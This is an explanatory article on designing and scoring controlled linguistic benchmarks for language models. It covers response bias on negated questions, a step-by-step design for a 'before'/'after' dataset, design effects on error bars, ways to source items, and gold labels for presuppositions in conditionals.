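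The researchers tested 29 models, mostly open-weight models from families such as Gemma, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1, along with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. They had the models answer directly, turning off step-by-step reasoning where possible and setting the two GPT-oss models to their lowest reasoning level.

Three measures summarise the four conditions. Writing V and I for accuracy on valid and invalid inferences, and "aff" and "neg" for affirmative and negated questions:

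Acc(Yes) = ½ (V.aff + I.neg)

Acc(No) = ½ (V.neg + I.aff)

Bias = Acc(Yes) − Acc(No)

Polarity sensitivity = ½ [(V.aff + I.aff) − (V.neg + I.neg)]

Floor = min(Acc(Yes), Acc(No))

Acc(Yes) and Acc(No) are the model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" and "no", respectively. Bias is the tendency to give one answer whatever the question. It is +1 for a model that always answers "yes" and −1 for one that always answers "no". Polarity sensitivity is how much accuracy drops when the question is negative. The floor is the lower of Acc(Yes) and Acc(No).

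For Opus 4.7, Acc(Yes) is ½ (0.892 + 0.248) = 0.570 and Acc(No) is ½ (0.762 + 0.870) = 0.816. Its bias is therefore −0.25 and its floor 0.570. The same calculation for two other models gives:

| | Qwen3 0.6B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, affirmative | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.892 |
| Valid, negated | 0.160 | 0.636 | 0.762 |
| Invalid, affirmative | 0.030 | 0.648 | 0.870 |
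| Invalid, negated | 0.878 | 0.491 | 0.248 |
| Overall accuracy | 54.8% | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Bias | +0.84 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Polarity sensitivity | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.38 |
| Floor | 0.095 | 0.642 | 0.570 |

Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, came close to always answering "yes", which its overall accuracy of 54.8% doesn't show. Qwen3 4B had a similar overall accuracy, 56.9%, but leaned heavily towards "no", with a bias of −0.57. The two Claude models also had nearly equal averages but quite different patterns.

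Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, the level expected from random guessing. The highest floor was Gemma 4 31B's, at 0.675. Overall accuracy is a poor guide partly because 11 of the 15 templates are valid, so a model that accepted every inference would score about 73%. Only four models scored above 75%.

The floor also fails to distinguish some kinds of failure. It is exactly 0.5 both for a model that accepts every inference and for one that reasons well but ignores negation, and neither model is biased towards "yes" or "no". Polarity sensitivity identifies the model that ignores negation, but only the four separate scores distinguish the model that accepts every inference from one that guesses at random.

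### How much of the failure comes from the wording?

Changing the names or the activity made little difference for most models, but accuracy fell sharply when Hasan and colleagues changed the form of the negation, replacing "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". Accuracy fell from 52.3% to 33.6% across all 29 models, from 78.5% to 17.5% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 78.1% to 20.8% for Opus 4.7.

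"Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" can sound like an invitation to agree. Romero and Han, in *Verum Focus in Negative Yes/No Questions*, explain that "Isn't Jane coming?" always conveys that the speaker expected her to come, while "Is Jane not coming?" need not. But the uncontracted form can convey the same expectation. They note that "Is she not coming too?" sounds like an old-fashioned version of "Isn't she coming too?". The answer can also be unclear, because English speakers can use either "yes" or "no" to convey either reply to a negative sentence, according to Goodhue and Wagner (2018) in *Intonation, yes and no*.

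The scores fit this explanation. Guessing would give about 50%, and the two Claude models did far worse. If they took the questions as invitations to agree, the gold labels should be reversed. Sonnet would then score 82.5% and Opus 79.2%, provided they answered only "yes" or "no". These scores are slightly higher than the ones they got with "incorrect" and "invalid". The models may have reasoned equally well in both cases but understood the question differently.

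The 29 models averaged 29.2% on "Does it not follow that…?", which the main results include even though they leave out "not correct" and "not valid". The other four negated forms averaged between 48.8% and 58.4%. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% when asked whether a conclusion was "valid" or "invalid", but only 50% when asked whether it "follows" or does "not follow". It answered about 98% of affirmative questions correctly overall, so nearly all its errors with "follow" must have been on the negated version.

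Some gold labels are also flawed. If Savir might be at the party, we cannot validly conclude either that Savir will probably be there or that Savir probably won't be. The question "Is it false that it is probable…?" therefore has no correct yes/no answer, but the benchmark counts "yes" as right. The same is true of "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not probable that…?". This may explain why strong models did worst on negated questions about invalid inferences. Gu and Chen avoid the problem by allowing the answer "cannot be determined" and keeping that label when they negate a question.

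Hasan and colleagues checked whether negation was responsible by computing a floor from affirmative questions alone. Ten models passed 0.5 instead of nine, and the new floors correlated strongly with the old ones (r = 0.90). They conclude that response bias does not depend on negation. That holds for the weakest models, such as Qwen3 0.6B, whose floor goes from 0.095 to 0.030. For some of the strongest, the change is large:

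| Model | Floor, all questions | Floor, affirmative questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.675 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.570 | 0.870 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.642 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.095 | 0.030 |

Most of the apparent weakness of Gemma 4 31B and Opus 4.7 thus comes from negated questions, where the wording and labels are least reliable. Sonnet still looks weak without those questions, since it accepted about a third of the invalid inferences in affirmative form.

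Part of that weakness may come from how the test items were written. Sonnet correctly rejected the inference from "Savir will probably come" and "Ashwin will probably come" to "both will probably come" in 96% of cases. It rejected the same kind of inference only 56% of the time when the premises were that Savir will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation. A reader may assume that the presentation is at the event, so Savir cannot give it without attending, and the conclusion does follow. The two versions were meant to differ only in wording, but they also differ in how strongly the two claims are connected.

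### Are the valid inferences really valid?

For two templates, Chancy Modus Tollens and Conditional to Comparative, the paper's logical formulas do not match the prompts. The first premise in the formulas is "probably, if Savir goes, Ashwin goes", but the prompts omit "probably" from that premise. The first template adds that Ashwin probably won't go and concludes that Savir probably won't either. The second concludes that Ashwin is at least as likely to go as Savir.

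Only the version in the prompts is valid. Suppose that out of 100 equally likely outcomes, both go in 40, Savir goes alone in 20 and neither goes in 40. The premise in the formulas, "probably, if Savir goes, Ashwin goes", is true because Ashwin goes in 40 of the 60 outcomes in which Savir does. It is also true that Ashwin probably won't go, because Ashwin goes in only 40 of the 100. Yet Savir goes in 60, so both conclusions are false. The prompts drop "probably" from the conditional, which rules out the 20 outcomes in which Savir goes alone. Savir then cannot be more likely to go than Ashwin, and both conclusions follow. The gold labels are therefore right for the prompts that the models saw but would be wrong for new items generated from the formulas.

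Yalcin (2012) uses an urn of 100 marbles to show that the position of a word such as "likely" can determine whether an argument is valid. Of the 40 big marbles, 30 are red, while only 10 of the 60 small ones are. If a marble drawn at random is big, it is likely to be red. The marble is not likely to be red, since only 40 of the 100 are. Concluding that the marble is not big looks like ordinary modus tollens ("if A then B; not B; therefore not A"), but the conclusion does not follow.

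Another template, Chancy Modus Ponens, goes from "probably A" and "if A then B" to "probably B". Neth's *Chancy Modus Ponens* (2019) gives a counterexample with three horses. Two red horses have a 55% and a 15% chance of winning, and a blue horse has a 30% chance. A red horse will probably win, and if a red horse wins, then if the favorite doesn't win, the other red horse does. But it is false that if the favorite doesn't win, the other red horse probably does, because the blue horse is twice as likely to win. Neth also proves that the inference is valid when B is a plain factual sentence with no "if" or "should" in it. The benchmark uses plain factual sentences about who will attend a party, so its label for this template is correct.

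Ding (2021), in *Regularity and Relative Likelihood*, lists the remaining seven valid patterns among the intuitively valid inferences. One of them, from "probably A" to "not probably not A", depends on how "probably" is defined. Hasan and colleagues define it as a probability of at least 0.5, so at exactly 0.5 both A and its negation count as probable and the inference fails. Ding's definition, "more likely than not", avoids this. When Hasan and colleagues left out that pattern and Conditional to Comparative, the number of models above 0.5 stayed at nine.

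### A low floor does not prove that a model cannot tell the difference

A model may distinguish valid from invalid inferences and still answer "yes" too readily. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures these separately. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models with the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

For affirmative questions about inferences, H is the share of valid inferences that the model accepts and FA is the share of invalid ones that it accepts. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 if the model accepts both kinds equally often. The criterion, c, is negative if it leans towards "yes". Applied to the affirmative questions in the probability benchmark, the formulas give:

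| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 97.0% | 0.87 | −2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 35.2% | 2.89 | −1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 13.0% | 2.36 | −0.06 |

Opus has the higher floor on these questions, but Sonnet has the higher sensitivity (d′). On this analysis, Sonnet loses points mainly because it accepts too many invalid inferences. The sensitivity ranking is fragile because the z-transform used to calculate d′ magnifies small differences near 100%. If Sonnet had accepted 97% of the valid inferences instead of 99.4%, its d′ would be 2.26, slightly below that of Opus. The figures also combine templates of very different difficulty.

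The distinction matters because a bias towards one answer may be easy to change. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models including Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2. Attempts to shift response bias reliably moved the criterion in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, but changed sensitivity in only three. Even the order of the answer options shifted the criterion. The direction of the bias can also depend on the template, although Hasan and colleagues call response bias a property of the model that persists across templates. Of the 29 models, 28 leaned towards "yes" on inferences from "probably" to "might", but only 12 did on inferences from "might" to "probably", where the other 17 leaned towards "no".

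## How is a controlled set built, step by step?

The benchmark on "probably" and "might" shows how much small choices of wording can harm a dataset before anyone tests a model. To see where these choices arise, suppose a researcher wants to know whether language models understand that "after" guarantees that the event it introduces happened, while "before" does not. "The mayor resigned after the council approved a tax cut" implies that the council approved it. If "before" replaces "after", the council may have approved the cut later or not at all.

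The researcher plans 25 event frames, each describing two events, such as a resignation and an approval. Combining each frame with two connectives, two clause orders and two question forms gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 25 = 200 items.

### Start from a theory that predicts the answers

The right answers need a basis beyond the researcher's hunch about each sentence, and for "before" and "after", linguists have supplied a theory. Rett (2020), in *Eliminating EARLIEST*, contrasts two sentences about Mozart. "Mozart died after he finished the Requiem" entails that he finished it, while "Mozart died before he finished the Requiem" does not. In an informal survey of 17 languages from seven families, speakers of every language reported this asymmetry, so researchers could build versions of the set in languages such as Turkish or Japanese.

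The theory is less definite about what "before" does convey. Ogihara and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Limitations of a modal analysis of before and after*, point out that "I left the country before anything happened" leaves open whether anything happened. "Max died before he saw his grandchildren" means that he never saw them, because he would have to be alive to do so. In other sentences, readers assume that the event took place. Condoravdi (2010), in *NPI licensing in temporal clauses*, gives a single analysis of "before" that covers both factual and non-factual uses, and Rett notes a surprising amount of disagreement about which sentences belong to which use.

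The safe prediction is therefore only that "before" does not by itself guarantee the event. In a set built on this prediction, the question should be whether the sentence guarantees the event, not whether the event happened, because many readers would guess, perhaps correctly, that the council did eventually approve the tax cut.

### List the conditions

These are the eight items for one frame, with their gold labels:

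| Sentence | Does the sentence establish that the council approved the tax cut? | Does the sentence leave open whether the council approved the tax cut? |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor resigned after the council approved the tax cut. | Yes | No |
| After the council approved the tax cut, the mayor resigned. | Yes | No |
| The mayor resigned before the council approved the tax cut. | No | Yes |
| Before the council approved the tax cut, the mayor resigned. | No | Yes |

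Only the connective is under test, but the researcher also varies clause order to avoid a confound. *Understanding Temporal Relations in Mandarin Chinese* explains that the connective and its position together decide whether a sentence mentions events in the order they happened. "After the council approved the tax cut, the mayor resigned" and "The mayor resigned before the council approved the tax cut" both do, while the other two sentences reverse the order. If the connective always came in the middle, every "before" sentence would follow the order of events and every "after" sentence would reverse it, so the researcher could not separate the effect of the connective from the effect of the order.

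Readers need more effort to process English sentences that begin with "before" than sentences that begin with "after", according to *"Before" and "after"*, a study of brain responses. *Temporarily Out of Order*, an experiment on children with autism, therefore used all four combinations of connective and position in Dutch. Participants heard a sentence and chose the picture of the event that happened first. *Burn After Reading* (2025) found some evidence of a similar effect in models that process images as well as text.

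The *WUGNECTIVES* dataset (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when the orders are unbalanced. It tests whether models can work out facts about invented things from connectives such as "because", "although" and "before". Some questions ask which of two events started first. Most of the connectives that put the earlier event first, such as "afterwards" and "later", cannot move to the front of the sentence, so a program that always picks the first event mentioned would get 92.5% of these items right. It would get only 56.4% right on connectives such as "after" and "once", most of which can move. Brubaker and colleagues reported both figures but could not tell whether the models had used this shortcut.

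In the invented set, a model that treats the order in which events are mentioned as the order in which they happened would do well on sentences that begin with "after" or have "before" in the middle, and badly on the other two kinds. Averaging its scores for each connective would hide this pattern, so the researcher should report the score for each of the four combinations of connective and position.

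### Stop world knowledge from giving the answer

"She defused the bomb before it exploded" would make a bad item, even though it describes an event that "before" does not guarantee. The word "defused" already implies that the bomb did not explode, so a model could answer correctly without using the word "before". The matching sentence, "She defused the bomb after it exploded", makes no sense, so a model that denies the explosion may be reinterpreting the sentence so that it is coherent.

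World knowledge can also point the other way:

| Sentence | Did the second event happen? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer defused the bomb before the bomb exploded. | No | Defusing a bomb prevents the explosion. |
| The engineer went home before the sun set. | Yes | The sun sets every day. |
| The mayor resigned before the council approved the tax cut. | Unknown | Nothing in the sentence or in common knowledge settles it. |

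The simplest control is to keep only frames in which the first event gives little indication of whether the second happened. The researcher can show people the first event alone ("The mayor resigned") and ask how likely the second is. Frames should be removed if people confidently judge the second event likely or unlikely, or if the sentence doesn't make sense with both connectives. Using each remaining frame with both connectives then controls for any background knowledge that still matters, since the same mayor and council appear in both versions.

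Another control is to remove background knowledge. Brubaker and colleagues used invented names, such as "Wugfest" and "Daxday", so that a model would have no facts about them. They also swapped the names so that a model with a preference for one name would score at chance. In a follow-up, they replaced the invented words in some items with familiar ones and made the right answers agree with common knowledge, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Scores rose, and larger models did better than smaller ones, which they had not clearly done with invented words. The 17 models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families and had at most 14 billion parameters. Only one, a Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, reasoned before answering.

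Invented names would suit the "before" and "after" set less well. A festival called Wugfest sounds like a regular event, so readers may assume that it took place. Invented names worked for Brubaker and colleagues because their questions were about the order of the events, not whether the events occurred.

A researcher who wants to know how strongly world knowledge affects a model can make it a condition by adding 25 frames like the bomb and 25 like the sunset, and reporting results for each kind separately. The labels become harder to defend, because the phrase "before the sun set" doesn't guarantee that the sun set, even though everyone assumes it did (see "Who decides what the right answer is?").

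### Choose the words and write the frames

Each word in a frame has to work in all four sentences. This rules out several natural choices:

- **Pronouns.** "Before it exploded, she defused the bomb" makes the reader wait to learn what "it" is, while the other clause order does not. Repeating the noun avoids this.
- **"Any" and "anyone".** Rett notes that "Amy left the party before anyone else arrived" is fine but becomes ungrammatical with "after".
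- **The past perfect.** "After the council had approved the tax cut" is natural, but "before the council had approved the tax cut" suggests that the approval was already under way or expected. The simple past works with both.
- **States.** "John met Mary after she was president" can mean that they met during her term or after it. Events with an endpoint, such as approving a tax cut, keep the "after" sentence clear.
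- **Words that reveal the outcome.** "Finally" and "managed to" imply success whatever the connective is.

The frames should also differ from each other. If ten of them involve officials resigning, the set mostly tests resignations. A researcher could take one or two frames from each of about 20 areas of life, such as health, sport, travel and cooking, and use a different verb for the tested event in each frame.

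Even with careful wording, putting "before" first may make the event sound more certain, as if the speaker were reminding the listener of something both already know. If people are less willing to call the event open in these sentences, the researcher should drop the affected frames or report the two positions separately.

### Word the question and balance the labels

The most natural question, "Did the council approve the tax cut?", with "yes", "no" and "can't tell" as possible answers, would make "can't tell" right for every "before" sentence and "yes" right for every "after" sentence. A model that answered "can't tell" by default would then get half the set right, even if it couldn't distinguish "before" from "after".

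Some questions ask what the sentence establishes and others ask what it leaves open, so 100 items have the answer "yes" and 100 have the answer "no". The answers are also balanced within each connective, clause order and question form. A classifier that is given only the sentence or only the question therefore scores 50%. A model that treats every clause as true gets all the "after" items right and all the "before" items wrong.

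This pair of questions also avoids the word "not", which caused trouble in the probability benchmark. But the two questions are opposites only if no sentence rules the event out. The sentence about defusing the bomb rules out an explosion, so the answer to both questions would be "no". "Establish" is also slightly technical. If it confuses people in a trial, "Can you be sure from this sentence that the council approved the tax cut?" may work better.

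A model could still learn to label everything in a "before" sentence as open. To catch this, the researcher can add a separate block of questions about the main clause. All four sentences establish that the mayor resigned, whichever connective they contain.

### Fix the answer format and split the data

Before testing any model, the researcher decides which replies count as valid answers. The prompt might ask for only "Yes" or "No" in one run, and for reasoning followed by a final "Yes" or "No" in another. The researcher also decides how to score replies such as "it depends". Counting them as wrong is reasonable if the report also gives their number, because refusing to choose on 30 items is a different problem from answering 30 items wrongly.

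For most models, Brubaker and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, but for the reasoning model they took the answer from the text it wrote. They caution that this difference makes a direct comparison difficult. A cleaner test is to run the same model with reasoning on and off and read its final answer the same way each time.

The researcher also needs items for trying out the prompt, and these must come from frames that are not in the test. If seven versions of the mayor's resignation helped to choose the prompt, the eighth would hardly be new as a test item. Five extra frames would provide 40 trial items and keep all 25 test frames for the test. Any worked examples shown to the model should also come from the extra frames.

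### Why 200 items are not 200 observations

A model that misreads "approved the tax cut" in one sentence will probably misread it in the other seven. The eight items from a frame therefore provide less information than eight items from different frames. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction for items built from templates:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

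effective number of items = n / design effect

Here n is the number of items, m is the number in each frame and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on items from the same frame. The 200 items are independent observations if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, a model gets all eight items in a frame right or all eight wrong, which leaves only 25 independent observations. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the 200 items measure average accuracy as precisely as about 44 independent items would.

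For a model that gets 80% right, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. Dividing by the effective number instead of 200 gives 6.0 points, which widens the 95% margin of error from about ±5.5 points to about ±12. An eight-point lead over another model could look secure with the first margin but would be well within the second.

The remedy is to write more frames. Adding versions of the same frames helps very little, as these designs show (all assume a correlation of 0.5 and 80% accuracy):

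| Design | Items | Design effect | Effective items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 frames, 8 items each | 200 | 4.5 | 44 | 6.0 points |
| 25 frames, 8 items each in 12 prompt wordings | 2,400 | 48.5 | 49 | 5.7 points |
| 100 frames, 2 items each | 200 | 1.5 | 133 | 3.5 points |
| 100 frames, 8 items each | 800 | 4.5 | 178 | 3.0 points |

With 25 frames and this correlation, adding rewordings can never raise the effective total above 50. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) shows the same effect with 400 texts and a correlation of only 0.1. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error grows from ±4.3 points when the texts come in groups of 10 to ±9.3 points when they come in groups of 50.

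Real benchmarks have this problem too. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated the 6,690 industrial maintenance questions in *DiagnosticIQ* from 118 rules written by experts. They estimate that the questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones, too few to separate the top three models. Repeated runs also can't replace new items. *GYROval* (2026) tests models' cultural values with 225 short scenarios. Treating its repeated runs as separate observations would raise the sample size to 6,750 and make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

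The correlation of 0.5 is only a planning assumption. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, with and without a correction for related questions. The correction tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. It nearly doubled it on MGSM, which has the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found even greater variation across nine pairs of closely ranked models on one benchmark, with design effects from about 1 to 31.5. Researchers therefore have to measure the correlation in their own results. Miller advises them to publish the number of groups next to the number of questions, and the software library *evalci* (2026) does the calculations.

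The same correlation can help when the researcher compares the two connectives. A difficult frame lowers the scores for "before" and "after" alike, so its difficulty cancels out of the difference. If accuracy is about 80% for both connectives and all eight items in a frame are equally correlated at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points, compared with 5.7 for 200 unrelated items. A set with 25 frames can therefore give a poor estimate of a model's overall accuracy but still show fairly well whether the connective matters.

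That advantage shrinks if a model handles "before" well in some frames and badly in others. The researcher can account for this variation by subtracting the "before" score from the "after" score within each frame and calculating the standard error from the 25 differences. The result is still approximate because 25 is a small sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

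### Where can the items come from?

Researchers can generate items from templates, pay people to create them by editing existing text, or have a language model write them.

**Templates.** *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, grouped under 12 phenomena of English grammar. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". For each set, linguists wrote a template that fixed the order of the phrases. A program then filled the template from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words, using labels for each word's grammar and meaning to choose words that could go together. The two sentences in a pair had to be the same length, counted in vocabulary entries, and differ in at most one entry.

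The program still produced odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that these do little harm, because both sentences in a pair are equally odd and a model only has to prefer one of them. This defence would not work for the bomb example, where changing "before" to "after" turns a sensible sentence into an absurd one. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for its implausible meanings and the small variety of its sentence structures.

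To check the labels, 20 crowd workers each judged the same five pairs from every set, making 6,700 judgments in all. At the stated rate of 25 cents for five judgments, this cost about $335. The majority agreed with the label for 96.4% of the pairs, and individual workers agreed 88.6% of the time. The researchers left out two further sets that failed the check. The workers saw only 335 of the 67,000 pairs, so confidence in the rest depends on the templates. A mistake in one template could affect all 1,000 of its pairs.

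For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to edit 2,500 film reviews and 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI. Each edit had to make a new label correct, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. For SNLI, workers changed only the premise or only the hypothesis. The researchers inspected every edited review over four weeks and rejected about 2%. For the SNLI pairs, three other workers checked each new label, and about 9% of the data was discarded. Workers spent about five minutes on a review and four on a sentence, and were paid $10,778.14 in total.

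Editing the premise changes the label but leaves the hypothesis the same. A classifier given only the hypothesis therefore gets the same input as before, and its score fell from 69.0% on the original SNLI pairs to 15.4% on the pairs with edited premises.

However, the edits do not isolate one phenomenon. Workers reversed a review's verdict by adding sarcasm, replacing adjectives or changing the rating, in one case from three stars to eight. Two workers who edited the same review often changed different words. On average, both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either changed, and the overlap was smaller still in long reviews. Some edits are also strained. To guarantee that a cyclist was tall, one worker put her in a "competition for people above 7 ft". Editing can also leave detectable traces. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, where guessing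 would give 50%, though it could barely do so for the SNLI pairs. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) add in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits, whether by people or programs, tend to produce simplistic changes.

**Model-written items.** Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, used GPT-5.4-mini to write Mini-minus-4, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in negation. It has 350 pairs each in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The prompts rotated through 20 everyday topics and allowed one kind of negation per language. In English, the instructions called for a form of "be" with an adjective, or "can", "will" or "should" with a verb. Such sentences can be negated by adding only "not", so "She will finish" becomes "She will not finish", whereas negating "She finished" also changes the verb, giving "She did not finish".

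A program checked that each negative sentence had the expected marker in the right place and no other negation. It also removed duplicates and divided the pairs into groups of 150, 100 and 100 that shared no predicates (verbs or adjectives). The check did not enforce every instruction. One published example, "She is at the store", has neither an adjective nor a word such as "will". This is harmless because adding "not" is still the only change.

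The researchers made a second set, FLORES-minus-4, from more natural sentences. They began with 1,012 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of translated texts, and filtered them down to 795 candidates. They excluded sentences with verbs such as "think", because "I don't think she left" usually means "I think she didn't leave". GPT-5.6 Luna then reversed the polarity of the main clause, which worked for 439 sentences. GPT-5.6 Terra checked the results, and 216 passed in all four languages.

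Humans did not routinely check the items in either set, although the procedure for FLORES-minus-4 sent doubtful cases to human review. The study's three human evaluators instead judged whether the automatic scoring of the models' translations was right. A checking model from the same family as the writing model may miss the same mistakes, so it would have been useful to have native speakers judge a sample of the items.

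Nguyen and colleagues altered models' internal activity during translation to see whether this could add a "not" to the translation. With English sentences from Mini-minus-4, it worked in 98.0% of cases for Gemma 3 4B, 98.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and 94.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. On FLORES-minus-4, the figures were 91.2%, 85.6% and 85.6%. The models translated directly, with Qwen's reasoning mode turned off. The sets used different scoring methods, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the short sentences alone would probably have made the method look too effective.

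The three sources compare as follows:

| Source | Control | Naturalness | Cost | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates (BLiMP) | High, since a program changes only the chosen words | Low | Expert time for the templates, then almost nothing per item | Odd meanings, repetitive structures, errors that affect a whole template |
| Human edits (Kaushik and colleagues) | Low, since each editor decides what to change | High, apart from strained edits | Four or five minutes of paid work per edit, plus checking | Several changes at once, differences between editors |
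| Model-written items (Nguyen and colleagues) | High if strict rules check the form | Low for Mini-minus-4, higher for FLORES-minus-4 | Little for writing, more if people check the items | Ignored instructions, repetition, mistakes that a similar model misses |

For the "before" and "after" set, a mixture of methods would work best. The researcher writes the 25 frames by hand, because each one requires judging what people would assume, and a program assembles the eight versions without accidental changes. If 44 effective items are too few, a language model can suggest another hundred or so frames. People should read every suggestion and reject those in which common knowledge settles the answer, as it does for the bomb.

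## Who decides what the right answer is?

A dataset might test whether a model concludes from "The engineer went home before the sun set" that the sun set. The right answer depends on where the gold label comes from. Some researchers derive labels from a semantic theory, an account of what the words and grammar of a sentence guarantee. Others ask people what they conclude from the sentence and use their answers. The two methods often give the same label, but their labels differ clearly on what "if" sentences presuppose.

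### The proviso problem

The words "his wife" in "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" presuppose that Theo has a wife. A presupposition in the second half of an "if" sentence sometimes disappears. For example, "If Theo has a wife, his wife hates sonnets" leaves open whether he has one, because the first half states this only as a condition.

Satisfaction theories, a leading family of accounts in semantics, explain this by proposing that the listener temporarily adds the first half (A) to what is already taken for granted, then checks whether the second half's presupposition (p) holds. The whole sentence therefore requires only "if A, then p". For the second sentence this is "if Theo has a wife, he has a wife", which is trivially true, so the theories correctly predict that the sentence presupposes nothing. For the first sentence they predict only "if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife",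 but listeners conclude that Theo has a wife, whatever he thinks of sonnets. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem.

Defenders of these theories add a second step. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes it. A listener who did not know about Theo's wife has to accommodate the presupposition, or adjust their assumptions so that the sentence makes sense. They can accept the weak "if A, then p" or strengthen it to p. On one account, they compare how likely p is in general with how likely it is given A. Being a scuba diver makes owning a wetsuit much more likely, so "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" may convey only that John has a wetsuit if he dives. Hating sonnets has no bearing on marriage, so the only plausible reason to assume that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets is that he has a wife anyway. After decades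 of work, linguists still disagree about how listeners choose between the weak and strong readings.

Suppose an NLI item has the Theo sentence as its premise and "Theo has a wife" as its hypothesis. The correct label is neutral if we use only the first step, but entailment if we go by what listeners conclude.

### Two labels for the same sentence

*Let's CONFER* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset built around this problem. GPT-3.5 wrote its 3,600 "if" sentences from linguists' templates. Adding versions with negation, a question or "Sam believes that…", along with some contradictory hypotheses, brought the total to 18,000 pairs. The sentences fall into five types, based on how the if-clause relates to the presupposition. Apart from the contradictory pairs, the gold label is neutral for the first three types and entailment for the last.

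The table shows recall, the share of gold labels that each model recovered, for sentences with possessives such as "his daughter". RoBERTa is a classifier trained on MNLI. The researchers prompted GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B to answer with a single letter, without examples or written reasoning.

| If-clause and presupposition | Example | RoBERTa | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter. | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
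| If-clause is more specific | If the king has a son over 30, the king's son is bald. | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Presupposition is more specific | If John has children, he'll bring his four-year-old daughter. | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| If-clause makes it likely | If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit. | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Unrelated | If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up. | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

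RoBERTa often accepts the presupposition even when the if-clause only supposes it, while Llama rarely accepts it at all. But the question in the prompt was whether the hypothesis "must always be true". A satisfaction theorist who read that question strictly would also answer "neutral" for John's sister, which is wrong under CONFER's labels. Llama's scores are consistent with either following the instruction or simply preferring "neutral".

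One linguist labelled all the pairs, and a computer science student who labelled a fifth of them agreed 99.86% of the time. This means the two applied the scheme consistently, but other readers might still disagree with the scheme itself. For example, *Let's CONFER* describes the conditional reading of the scuba diver example as the natural one, which would make "John has a wetsuit" neutral, but a later dataset by the same four researchers labels it an entailment.

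That later work, *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026), expanded 900 CONFER pairs labelled entailment to about 8,500 and gave every pair a second label based on theory, which is always neutral. On the original 900 pairs, RoBERTa and a similar classifier, DeBERTa, matched the human label every time, and so never matched the theory's label. Llama 3.2 1B, answering with a single letter, matched the human label for 74% to 86% of items, depending on the sentence type, and Gemma 3 1B did poorly.

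The 100% and the 0% are the same finding, since the two labels differ on all of these pairs. A program that always answered "entailment" would get the same scores. The informative items are those on which both labels are neutral. For example, "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit" gives no reason to think that Matt has a wetsuit. The models recognised only 24% to 52% of such altered items as neutral, which is a failure by either standard.

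The "human" labels in this dataset also need careful interpretation, because they are an expert's view of what people conclude. They come from CONFER and from one computational linguist who reviewed the new items.

### What ordinary readers conclude

For their study of human and model ratings, Azin and colleagues asked 120 English speakers how likely the presupposition was, on a scale from 0 to 7. The 90 sentences combined 30 presuppositions with if-clauses that were relevant, somewhat relevant or irrelevant to them. Thirty other people had already rated how likely each presupposition was with each kind of if-clause. Half of the 120 readers also saw a line of background, such as "Jack is from Ottawa". For those 60 readers, the published statistical model implies these average ratings:

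| Presupposition | Relevant if-clause | Irrelevant if-clause |
|---|---|---|
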